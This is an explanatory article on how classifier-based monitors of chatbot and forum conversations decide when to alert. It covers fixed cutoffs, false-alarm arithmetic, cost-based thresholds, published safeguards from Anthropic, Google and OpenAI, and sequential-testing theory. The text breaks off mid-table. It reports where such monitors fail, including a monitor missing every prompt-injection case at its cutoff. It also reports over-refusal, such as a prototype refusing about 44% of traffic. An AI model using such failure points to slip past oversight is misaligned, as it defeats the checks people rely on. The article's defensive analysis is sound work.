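# Fixed Cutoffs and Learned Decision Policies in Classifier-Based Monitoring

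## Scores, triggers and errors in a running conversation

Classifier-based monitoring automatically checks conversations while they are under way. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort cases into classes. It runs after every turn and estimates how likely the conversation is to be harmful or to become so. Online forums use such monitors to warn moderators of discussions that are likely to turn into quarrels, and companies that run chatbots use them to catch users who are working step by step towards something dangerous. The monitor also needs a way to decide when a series of estimates should trigger an alert, because an early alert is based on little evidence but waiting for more may make the alert too late to be useful.

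A monitor therefore has two parts. The classifier produces a *score*, its estimate after a given turn of the probability that the conversation is or will become harmful. The *trigger* is the rule that turns scores into a decision to alert or to wait for another turn. Most triggers alert as soon as the score passes a fixed *cutoff*, often called a threshold. This rule is so simple that it is easy to overlook as a separate part of the monitor. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) argue in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that research on online discussions has overlooked it, with new models improving how the score is computed but leaving the decision to a cutoff.

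Researchers on early classification of time series, who try to classify a series of measurements before all of them have arrived, distinguished the classifier from the trigger earlier. In *Early Classification of Time Series*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) call a method "separable" if one component classifies and another, the trigger, decides when to commit to the answer. The distinction matters to them in practice because a fair comparison of triggers requires using the same classifier with each. Separation can also make results worse, because the classifier is trained without regard to the trigger and its errors affect the trigger's decisions. Separable designs still dominate the field, according to *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026).

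### Where the evidence comes from

Experiments on triggers come from three settings, which differ in what the monitor is waiting for.

- In the moderation of human discussions, the event is a personal attack or a comment that moderators remove for rudeness, and the alert is a notice to a moderator or to the participants.
- In the safety monitoring of chatbots, the event is the first turn at which the exchange shows a defined safety risk, and the alert halts the chatbot's output or sends the conversation to a stronger check or a human reviewer.
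- In early classification of time series, the event is the class that the full series turns out to have (a cyber-attack in progress, say), and the alert is a prediction of that class before the series is complete.

Some experiments in the chatbot setting monitor a model that is solving a mathematical problem, so the "harm" is a wrong answer. Some monitors also do more than alert. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) chooses at each turn whether to let the turn pass, probe the user's intent, steer the reply towards something safer or refuse outright.

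### The first-crossing rule

In an invented five-turn conversation on a cycling forum, Ann asks Ben where his figures on helmets come from, and the classifier gives a score of 0.10. Ben tells her to read the post before replying (0.35). Ann asks whether Ben has ever read anything on the subject (0.72). Ben admits that his link was broken and posts a new one (0.40). Ann thanks him, and the conversation ends with a score of 0.15.

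Write s(t) for the score after turn t, and c for the cutoff. The first-crossing rule alerts at turn

τ = min { t : s(t) > c }

and stays silent if no score ever passes c. With a cutoff of 0.60 the alert comes at turn 3. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use the same rule for chatbots, except that their score is the probability that the output is safe, so their monitor raises the alarm when the score falls below the cutoff.

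Some score passes the cutoff exactly when the highest score does, so the verdict on the whole conversation depends only on max s(t). *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a study of monitors for AI agents, uses this equivalence to set its cutoffs. In Ann and Ben's conversation, the 0.72 determines the verdict, and neither Ben's apology nor twenty more friendly turns would change it.

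Triggers are often treated as final, partly because their effects can't be undone. A moderator who has opened the discussion has already spent the time, and a chatbot that has broken off its answer has already annoyed the user. The other reason is a scoring convention. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators generally treat a model's first trigger as its final decision and ignore its later forecasts. This convention is less suited to a tool that shows participants the current risk while they write, since the tool could lower its warning when tempers cool. Research on early classification also considered only irrevocable decisions until *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2021) let the program revoke a decision and found that this significantly improved performance.

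Tran and colleagues propose a measure called *forecast recovery* that takes later scores into account. It is the share of test conversations in which the model triggered but ended below the cutoff and no attack came, minus the share in which the model did the same and an attack came. For Gemma2 9B, the language model with the highest accuracy of the thirteen they tested on a large set of Reddit discussions, the two shares were 8.4% and 6.6%. A fall in the score after an alert was therefore a real but weak sign of recovery.

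### The unknown horizon

After turn 3, nothing in the conversation shows whether Ben will apologise, lash out or close the page. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, call this the *unknown horizon*, because a conversation can have any length and the event can come at any point in it. Earlier researchers mostly avoided this problem. Some gave their models everything up to the event, which requires knowing when the event will happen. Others judged each conversation on a window of fixed length, often its opening. A short window misses tension that builds later, and a long one may not end until after the attack. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil instead computed a new score after every comment, which led to the trigger problem in its present form.

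Suppose the first four turns of the helmet quarrel and their scores stay the same, but at turn 5 Ann calls Ben a liar and a fraud. An alert at turn 3, which was a mistake in the friendly version, is now correct. A trigger that held off until turn 4 and did not fire at 0.40 would get the friendly version right but miss the attack. No trigger that uses only these four scores can get both versions right, because the two are identical up to turn 4. A better trigger can reduce one kind of error with a relatively small increase in the other, or use information in the pattern of scores that a cutoff ignores, but it cannot add information that the scores lack.

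Deciding when to stop waiting is easier with time series. In the standard problem, every series has a known length T and the program must answer by step T, so a trigger can use the number of remaining steps to estimate the value of waiting. A conversation has no such deadline, which matters when applying a method from one field in the other.

### Counting errors by conversation

Evaluators count errors by conversation because a single alert decides the verdict. A harmful conversation is a *true positive* if the trigger alerts before the attack, and a *false negative* if it alerts only during or after the attack, or not at all. A harmless conversation is a *false positive* if the trigger alerts at any turn and a *true negative* if it never does. The ten invented conversations below include both versions of the helmet quarrel, as numbers 5 and 8.

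| Conversation | Turns | Outcome | First alert | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | harmless | none | true negative |
| 2 | 10 | harmless | turn 7 | false positive |
| 3 | 8 | harmless | none | true negative |
| 4 | 12 | harmless | turn 4 | false positive |
| 5 | 5 | harmless | turn 3 | false positive |
| 6 | 15 | harmless | none | true negative |
| 7 | 8 | harm at turn 8 | turn 4 | true positive |
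| 8 | 5 | harm at turn 5 | turn 3 | true positive |
| 9 | 10 | harm at turn 10 | turn 7 | true positive |
| 10 | 7 | harm at turn 7 | none | false negative |

The usual measures all follow from these counts and from the turn of each alert.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | share of harmless conversations with at least one alert | 3 of 6, or 50% |
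| Recall (power) | share of harmful conversations with an alert in time | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Precision | share of conversations with an alert that are true positives | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Accuracy | share of all conversations with the right verdict | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Horizon | turns from alert to event, averaged over true positives | 3 turns |
| Detection delay | fraction of the conversation over at the alert, averaged over true positives | 0.6 |

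A trigger's *operating point* is its false alarm rate and recall at a given setting. Changing the cutoff changes both. When Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) raised the cutoff of their chatbot monitor from 0.3 to 0.7 in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, the false alarm rate fell from 18.6% to 9.8%, recall fell from 91.8% to 85.7%, and the average advance warning fell from 3.32 turns to 2.07.

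Precision and accuracy also depend on how common harmful conversations are. Researchers usually test on balanced sets, in which half the conversations derail, but Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil warn that real derailment is much rarer. On such a set, Gemma2 9B had a recall of 76.1%, a false alarm rate of 34.2% and a precision of 69.1%. If only one discussion in a hundred derailed, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 2%. Kim and colleagues cite a study of a forecasting tool in which 62% of users named false alarms as a common issue.

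The average horizon can mislead because it leaves out the conversations that the trigger missed. If the trigger had caught conversation 10 at turn 6, recall would have risen to 100% and the average horizon would have fallen from 3 turns to 2.5, even though the monitor had improved. A long horizon can also result from alerting too readily. Among the thirteen models in Tran and colleagues' study, the one with the longest average horizon, 4.7 turns, also had the highest false alarm rate, 55.5%. Gemma2 9B had an average horizon of 3.9 turns.

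Two of these terms have other meanings in change detection, the branch of statistics that tries to find when a data stream's behaviour changes. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the "false alarm rate" as the reciprocal of the mean time to a false alarm, so an average of one false alarm per 200 turns is a rate of 0.005, whatever share of conversations contain one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) measures detection delay from the change to the alarm, given that no alarm came before the change. This delay is hard to measure in conversations because someone would have to label the turn at which the discussion started to go wrong, and Tran and colleagues think such labels are difficult, perhaps impossible, to collect. The table uses Schirmer and colleagues' definition of delay, which needs only the length of the conversation. Their measure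 of power is also slightly more lenient than recall as defined above, because they label the whole sequence as safe or unsafe, so an alarm at the very last step still counts as a detection.

### Few errors per turn, many per conversation

The false alarm rate depends on how errors are spread across conversations as well as on how many turns are scored wrongly. The six harmless conversations in the table have 60 turns in total. If only one turn scored above the cutoff in each of the three false alarms, as in the helmet quarrel, the monitor was wrong on 3 of 60 turns, or 5%, but on half of the conversations. If all three errors had fallen in one conversation, the error rate per turn would still be 5%, but the false alarm rate would be only 17%.

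If each turn of a harmless conversation carries the same chance p of a false crossing, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 23% over five turns and 54% over fifteen. In *FLAME*, Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to a filter they had deployed in a medical chatbot. An error rate of 1% per message implies false alarms in 4.9% of five-message chats, or 9.5% if the filter checks the user's messages as well as the replies. In actual use, the rate of reported sessions with a false alarm was only about 1.8 times the per-message rate. The researchers attribute the gap to real use leaning heavily towards safe topics. Errors probably also cluster, so a chat that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another.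 However, the count leaves out false alarms that users did not report.

Lin and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 5.3% in dialogues of up to three turns and 19.3% in dialogues of eight or more. They attribute the increase to the greater complexity of long dialogues, which give more openings for error. Accumulation over turns might explain most of it, since a constant 1.8% chance of a false alarm per turn would yield 5.3% over three turns and just under 20% over twelve. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the same problem outside conversations, for a detector that runs at every step of a model's generation process.

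The problem remains even if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches observed frequency, so that 70% of the cases scored 0.7 turn out harmful. Calibration does not determine the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that ever cross the cutoff. Suppose that 1,000 conversations set off an alert at 0.7 and that the score is exactly right, so that 300 of them are harmless. Those 300 are 60% of the harmless conversations on a service that has 500 of them, and 3% on a service that has 10,000. Sadhuka and colleagues tested monitoring on agents that answer questions. On one dataset, they treated the raw score as a probability and set the cutoff for a false alarm rate of 40%, but the actual rate was 60%. Recalibrating the scores did not reliably bring the rate under its target.

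## How the fixed cutoff is chosen and why it is so common

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not determine where to put the cutoff. Developers usually choose the cutoff using *held-out data*, meaning conversations not used to train the classifier. They score these conversations, try a range of cutoffs, and keep the one that does best by some measure.

An invented example with 100 harmless and 100 harmful conversations shows that the choice of measure matters a great deal. For now, the example ignores individual turns and gives each conversation a single calibrated score. The last column counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9.

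| Cutoff | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 2 | 73% | 70 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 7 | 80.5% | 95 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 16 | 83% | 162 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 28 | 81% | 262 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 54 | 72% | 488 |

A developer who wants the highest accuracy will choose a cutoff of 0.5. One who may flag no more than 2% of harmless conversations must raise the cutoff to 0.9 and accept 54 misses. One who wants the lowest cost will lower it to 0.1 and accept 52 false alarms.

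### Maximising accuracy

Researchers who forecast quarrels in forum discussions usually choose the cutoff that maximises accuracy. Tran and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data as a development set and pick the cutoff with the highest accuracy on it. For a single decision with a calibrated score, the best cutoff should be 0.5, since above that point an alert is more likely to be right than wrong. Yet 28 of the 30 best cutoffs for their six strongest models were above 0.5, and the 30 averaged 0.65.

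They suspect that the models overrate the danger of heated moments in the middle of a conversation because of their training. The models learn only from conversations as they stood just before the final comment, so a quarrel that cooled down appears in the training data only after it has cooled. Even if the scores are accurate, it may make sense to demand better than even odds, because an alert is final, while a monitor that has not yet raised one at 0.55 can still wait for another turn.

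Tuning the cutoff raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points. Gemma2 9B gained the most, going from 67.4% to 71.0%. Without tuning, it scored below a tuned RoBERTa-large (68.6%), a much smaller and older model. Tran and colleagues point out that several earlier studies never mention tuning, so some published differences between models may be due to differences in their cutoffs.

Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never alerts is right 99.99% of the time. A monitor with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1% is right only 99.90% of the time, so maximising accuracy would favour the monitor that never alerts.

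### Permitting a fixed flag rate

A company with millions of users has plenty of ordinary traffic and few known cases of harm, so it can set the cutoff from the traffic alone. It takes a sample, records the highest score in each conversation, sorts these scores and places the cutoff so that only the share of conversations allowed to trigger an alert lies above it. If that share is 0.1% of 10,000 conversations, ten may score above the cutoff, so the cutoff equals the eleventh-highest score. The company doesn't have to label the sample if harm is rare, because the flag rate is then close to the false alarm rate.

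This method limits how often false alarms disturb users. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) states the procedure mathematically for a detector of unsafe content, and notes that controlling false alarms does not by itself bound the share of unsafe cases that the detector misses.

A rate of 0.1% sounds very low, but when harm is rare it still produces mostly false alarms. Take a million conversations, of which one in 10,000, or 100, are harmful. With 90% recall the monitor catches 90 of them. A false alarm rate of 0.1% on the other 999,900 adds 1,000 false alarms. Precision is therefore

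90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

and a reviewer goes through about eleven harmless conversations for each harmful one. Better recall would hardly help: if the monitor caught all 100, precision would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. This is why operators of monitors on general traffic care so much about very small false alarm rates, at which most research on forum discussions, with its rates of 30% to 40% on balanced data, offers little guidance.

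### Minimising expected cost

A developer who can say how bad each error is can derive the cutoff directly. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the principle: given the probability of each class, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the score, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) · c_FP on average. Silence is wrong with probability p and costs p · c_FN. The alert is cheaper when

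(1 − p) · c_FP < p · c_FN

which rearranges to

p > p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm is a loss of 1 and a miss is a loss of 9, the cutoff p* is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. At a score of 0.2, alerting has an average loss of 0.8 and staying silent has an average loss of 1.8, so the monitor should alert. At 0.05, the average losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so it should stay silent. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two losses. When they are equal, p* is 0.5, so maximising accuracy is a special case of this rule.

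The probability used in the formula must be accurate for the traffic the monitor will run on. The scores in the table above are calibrated for a set in which half the conversations are harmful. On a service where one in 10,000 is harmful, the odds of harm at any score are about 10,000 times lower. A score of 0.9 (odds of nine to one) corresponds to a real probability of about 0.0009. To reach a real probability of 0.1, a conversation would need a score of 0.9991 on the old scale. Quite a low p* may therefore produce a cutoff that looks extremely strict on the classifier's scale.

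Calibration is also never perfect in practice. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides, states that the theoretical cutoff can fail because the data are finite or the type of model is wrong. The remedy is to measure the total cost at each cutoff on validation data and choose the cutoff with the lowest. In the slides' credit example, the theoretical cutoff is 0.75, but the best measured cutoff for one common type of model differs substantially.

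Comparing the harm from false alarms and misses can also show whether a monitor is worth running. In the million conversations above, the 1,000 false alarms do 1,000 units of harm. If each miss does nine units, the 90 catches prevent 810, so the monitor does more harm than it prevents. It breaks even when a miss does about eleven times as much harm as a false alarm. For help with a serious weapon, the ratio is presumably far higher, though any particular figure is hard to defend.

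Another option is to reduce the harm a false alarm does. If an alert only sends the conversation to a second, more accurate classifier, a false alarm might do a hundredth of the harm it did before, and p* would fall from 0.1 to about 0.001. This is the reason for using a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every conversation and one that needs more checks those the first has flagged.

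The derivation compares alerting now with never alerting. A monitor that will check again after the next turn can also wait, and the formula does not account for the value of waiting.

### What companies disclose

Anthropic has published the most detail about its cutoffs. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard the chatbot Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules, called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which has one classifier for the user's input and another for Claude's output. The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the system uses the first-crossing rule to decide when to stop the answer.

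Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of cutoffs for the two classifiers and kept the one with the highest recall on a collection of attempted attacks, subject to limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the false alarm rate for multi-turn queries by at most 0.5 percentage points, and the rate for single-turn queries could not exceed 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake, the classifiers could raise the false alarm rate by at most 5 points. With the chosen cutoffs, the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations from the live service rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. An earlier prototype that prioritized robustness refused about 44% of traffic.

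*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of classifiers. The cutoffs of the main classifiers were set to give a refusal or flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat. One version was a two-stage cascade. The second classifier's cutoff gave the same 0.1% rate when that classifier ran alone. The first classifier's cutoff was instead set low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, regardless of how many harmless exchanges it also flagged. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. The first classifier used only about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it ran on every exchange.

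The final version reduced the compute needed by using a *linear probe* as the first stage. This is a very small classifier that takes as input the guarded model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system based its decision on a weighted average of the two classifiers' outputs. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

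Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the earlier generation's 0.38%, but the improvement is smaller than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals over a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. Their own version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of production traffic, so on that comparison the reduction is about a third. The first two-stage version flagged even less, 0.036%. The final version improved on it mainly by using about an eighth of the computation, and it also had fewer serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts to break it. The 0.05% counts every flag, whether or not the query was harmful, so it doesn't measure precision.

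In both generations, the classifier's training takes the trigger into account, so the two are not cleanly separated. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each token's score with the highest score so far in the answer, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. Cunningham and colleagues heavily penalize a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

Google's nearest equivalent is a set of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choose the cutoff that minimises a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. The data for choosing the cutoff contain only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in effect the rule minimises

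10 × false alarm rate + miss rate

Weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate can still mean that a miss counts as the worse error, because the false-alarm rate is a share of harmless prompts and the miss rate is a share of attacks, which are much rarer. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, there are about 10,000 times as many chances for a false alarm as for a miss. The ten-to-one weighting then amounts to counting one miss as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

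Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it because the probes missed too many. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the higher weight increased the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. It also reduced the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, and of multi-turn attacks missed from 39% to 26%. The weights reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and changing them here affected recall more than many changes of model would.

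They also tested a cascade with two cutoffs on one score. A prompt passes if it scores below the lower cutoff and is flagged if it scores above the upper one, and a language model classifies the prompts in between. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since drawn on these findings to put probes into its public Gemini services, but the paper does not give the cutoffs used there.

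Google also offers content filters to developers who build on Gemini. According to Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, the filter blocks content if the probability of harm exceeds the threshold. Developers set the threshold by choosing a named level instead of a number. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a second method that considers the severity of the harm as well as its probability. These filters are off by default, as Google's *Safety settings* explains, but protections against core harms such as child endangerment always apply, and developers cannot adjust them.

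OpenAI discloses less. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The guide says that a flag means the actions need review and explains what the developer should do next, but it gives no score, cutoff or other decision rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from across conversations. This safeguard may apply a cutoff to a combined score, or it may use a more elaborate method.

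Open guard models are downloadable language models trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Users can set their own cutoff, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) describes 0.5 as the common practice. In its tests on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, two of these models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had their highest F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, at a cutoff of around 0.1. The default of 0.5 is therefore too high for these guard models, although it was too low for nearly all the models that forecast quarrels. It probably remains common because software sets it by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives 0.5 as the default for probabilities and warns that it is "most likely not optimal".

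The claim that most deployed monitors use a fixed cutoff rests on a handful of documents. These are good evidence that it is the usual choice among developers who publish their rule, but much weaker evidence about monitors in general, because nobody has counted how many use one and a company with a more elaborate rule may prefer not to describe it to attackers. The published systems are also less simple than the phrase "fixed cutoff" suggests. Anthropic's final version applies its first cutoff to a running average of scores, and both Anthropic and Google have used cascades. Google's probes classify a whole prompt at once, so they are evidence that developers use fixed cutoffs, but not that they apply them turn by turn.

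### Why developers prefer it

A fixed cutoff is appealing largely because it is a single number. An operator who receives too many complaints can raise it without retraining the classifier. This works only if the scores are spread out enough for a small change to have a small effect. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one, so moving the cutoff between those extremes would change few verdicts. With false alarms limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

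A cutoff is also specific to the classifier it was chosen for. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) shows this with two camera-based fire detectors. To miss no more than 5% of fires, one needed a typical cutoff of 0.277 and the other 0.420. An operator who replaces a monitor's classifier but keeps the old cutoff in effect chooses a new operating point without checking it.

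Setting a cutoff takes little labelled data, particularly if the developer uses ordinary traffic. The amount depends on how strict the limit on false alarms is and how confident the developer wants to be of meeting it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed for a given limit. Keeping the false alarm rate to at most 5%, with 95% confidence, takes at least 59 cases, and with only 59 the cutoff must be the highest score among them. A limit of 0.1% takes at least 2,995 cases at the same confidence. Collecting that many is easy for a large chatbot service but hard for a specialised agent. One of Gao's tests had 23 independent cases, too few even for a limit of 10%.

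A developer also can't tell from harmless cases what the monitor will miss. On a test of agents that had read text with malicious instructions hidden in it, one of Gao's monitors ranked a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one about 92% of the time. At the cutoff meant for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 harmful cases. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and treats the result as tentative, but it shows that a classifier can rank cases well and still be useless at a cutoff its operator can accept. A developer therefore needs labelled harmful cases to check whether the cutoff works, even though setting it takes only harmless ones.

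Speed is a fairly weak argument for a fixed cutoff, because nearly all the computing time goes into the score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. Comparing the score with a cutoff takes one more operation, and a running average adds only a few operations and one stored number. Live monitors do have to be fast. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on deployed language models, aims to let a probe stop a request before the next token and to observe the model without slowing it down. The need for low delay is a good reason to avoid triggers that call another language model or simulate the rest of the conversation, but it is hardly a reason to avoid rules that use earlier scores.

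Auditors like a cutoff because they can check any single alert by seeing whether its score passed. Checking that the cutoff delivers the promised false alarm rate takes more work. In Gao's test of agents, which counted any alarm in ten attempts at a task, cutoffs meant to give a 10% rate gave 18.7% with one monitor and 20.0% with another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger gap for a guardrail that compares the text of agents' messages. Its cutoff gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, but on new kinds of harmless task it flagged 7.8% of the first model's replies and 35.9% of the second's. For the first model, moving to this stricter cutoff had also reduced the number of harmful cases caught from 11 of 19 to 1. The rate can also be lower than intended. Anthropic's classifiers flagged less of the production traffic than the 0.1% set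 on WildChat. An auditor therefore has to measure the rate on the traffic being monitored, and measure it again as that traffic changes after launch.

There is also a theoretical argument for the cutoff. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* proves that, for one-off decisions judged by any of a very broad class of performance measures, no rule can beat a well-placed cutoff on the true probability of the outcome. The proof does not cover a monitor that can wait for another turn before deciding.

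## What a single cutoff assumes about the conversation

Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics about when to stop collecting data, allows for waiting, and its classical results still favour a constant cutoff. However, those results depend on conditions that conversations only partly meet.

### When a constant cutoff is optimal

Abraham Wald founded the field in the 1940s with a test that chooses between two explanations of a stream of data. In monitoring, the explanations could be that a user is harmless or that the user is planning something harmful. Each message has a *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability if the user is harmful divided by its probability if the user is harmless. Wald's test adds up the logarithms of these ratios and stops when the total leaves a fixed interval, at the top for "harmful" and at the bottom for "harmless". *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky,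 Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main result. If, under each explanation, the observations are independent and all follow one known distribution, no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever explanation is true.

A version of the test that uses probabilities is easier to compare with a monitor. In *Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* (2013), each observation and each kind of wrong verdict carries a fixed penalty. The rule with the lowest total penalty stops when the probability of one explanation leaves a fixed interval. A monitor needs only one end of that interval, because reading another turn takes little compute and the operator has no reason to stop watching a conversation that looks harmless.

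In 1963 Albert Shiryaev solved a problem closer to a conversation that turns into a quarrel, in which the data start out normal and change at an unknown moment. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm and c for each observation taken after the change. Until the change happens, it has the same chance of happening at every step. Shiryaev proved that the best rule raises the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has already happened reaches a constant threshold. This is the first-crossing rule, with that probability as the score.

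The constant is easy to choose if the aim is to limit false alarms. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a cutoff of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. If the rule waits for a probability of 0.99, at most 1% of its alarms are false. For a monitor, this would be a guarantee about precision, but it has little bearing on the false alarm rate, which is measured on harmless streams. Shiryaev's problem has no such streams because the change always comes eventually.

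The reason the cutoff stays constant is visible in the equation behind the rule. Let V(p) be the lowest expected cost from now on when the probability of a change stands at p. Stopping costs 1 − p, the chance that the alarm is false. Waiting costs c if the change has already happened, plus the expected cost from the next step on:

V(p) = min { 1 − p, c · p + E[V(p′) | p] }

Here p′ is the probability after the next observation. *Quickest Change Detection* derives Shiryaev's rule from an equation of this kind. The number of the step does not appear in it, and neither does the path that led to p. If stopping is cheaper at 0.9 on step 5, it is also cheaper at 0.9 on step 50. The history drops out because of four assumptions:

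- p is the true probability given everything observed so far.
- p alone determines how likely each value of p′ is.
- A false alarm costs the same at every turn, and so does a turn of delay.
- The chance that trouble starts is the same at every turn, and so is the chance that the conversation ends.

Conversations strain all four, most obviously the second, since people write each message in reply to earlier ones. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that the proof for Wald's test fails when observations depend on each other. The test still comes close to the optimum as the permitted error rates shrink towards zero, provided that evidence builds up at a steady rate in the long run. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* reports a similar result for Shiryaev's rule. These results are good reasons to expect a cutoff to do well on a long stream of data under a strict limit on errors, but because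 they depend on long-run behaviour, they are much less reassuring for a forum quarrel that ends after ten comments.

### How a deadline moves the cutoff

The fourth assumption fails if the operator knows when the conversation will end. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad. On the last turn, no further messages will arrive, so the monitor should alert at any probability above 0.5. One turn earlier, another message could still change the verdict, so the cutoff should be higher than 0.5. The best cutoff therefore falls as the conversation nears its end.

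In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu prove that the optimal rule for the timed two-way choices neuroscientists study has an upper and a lower cutoff that move towards each other over time. If the deadline is fixed, the cutoffs meet by the last chance to answer. In simulations, they converged earlier when the deadline was uncertain, because the danger of running out of time was spread over more of the trial. The proof requires that the deadline never become less pressing as time passes, and that the penalty for missing it be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty for missing it is smaller, the cutoffs may move apart.

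If every turn has the same chance of being the last, the expected number of remaining turns never changes, so the best cutoff stays constant. A fixed cutoff can therefore suit a conversation of unknown length better than one of known length.

The best schedule also depends on whether an early alert is worth more than a late one. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers a test that must detect an effect by a deadline while limiting false alarms, with no reward for detecting it early. The best such test makes most of its detections near the deadline, and when the data follow a normal distribution, it can't make any before the last step. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses a different objective and also finds that the best boundary changes from step to step for a single hypothesis with a fixed horizon.

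In many conversations, a warning is only useful before the harm occurs. A personal attack therefore sets a deadline for warning of it, while a harmless conversation has no such deadline. In *Grab It Before It's Gone*, Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025) analyse deadlines that depend on the hidden truth in this way. In their example, a company is interviewing a candidate who may accept another job, and strong candidates become unavailable sooner than weak ones. Under their general assumptions, the best boundary need not move in one direction or even be continuous. A developer who wants to vary the cutoff by turn would therefore have to learn from data how soon harm tends to occur.

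### The same score, different decisions

The second assumption matters most for choosing a trigger. Suppose two conversations, A and B, both have an accurate score of 0.7, and a false alarm and a miss each carry a loss of 1. In A, the next message will be informative, moving the score to 0.95 with probability 2/3 or to 0.2 with probability 1/3. In B, the next message will reveal nothing, so the score will stay at 0.7.

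Alerting now costs 0.30 in both, the chance that the conversation is harmless. If the monitor waits in A, it will alert at 0.95, with an expected loss of 0.05, or stay silent at 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.20. The average is

2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.10

so waiting costs 0.10 plus the cost of the delay. It is the better choice as long as the delay costs less than 0.20. In B, waiting leaves the loss at 0.30 and adds the cost of the delay, so the monitor should alert at once.

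No cutoff can do both. The table assumes that the next turn is the last one and that delaying the decision until then adds a penalty of 0.10.

| Rule | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
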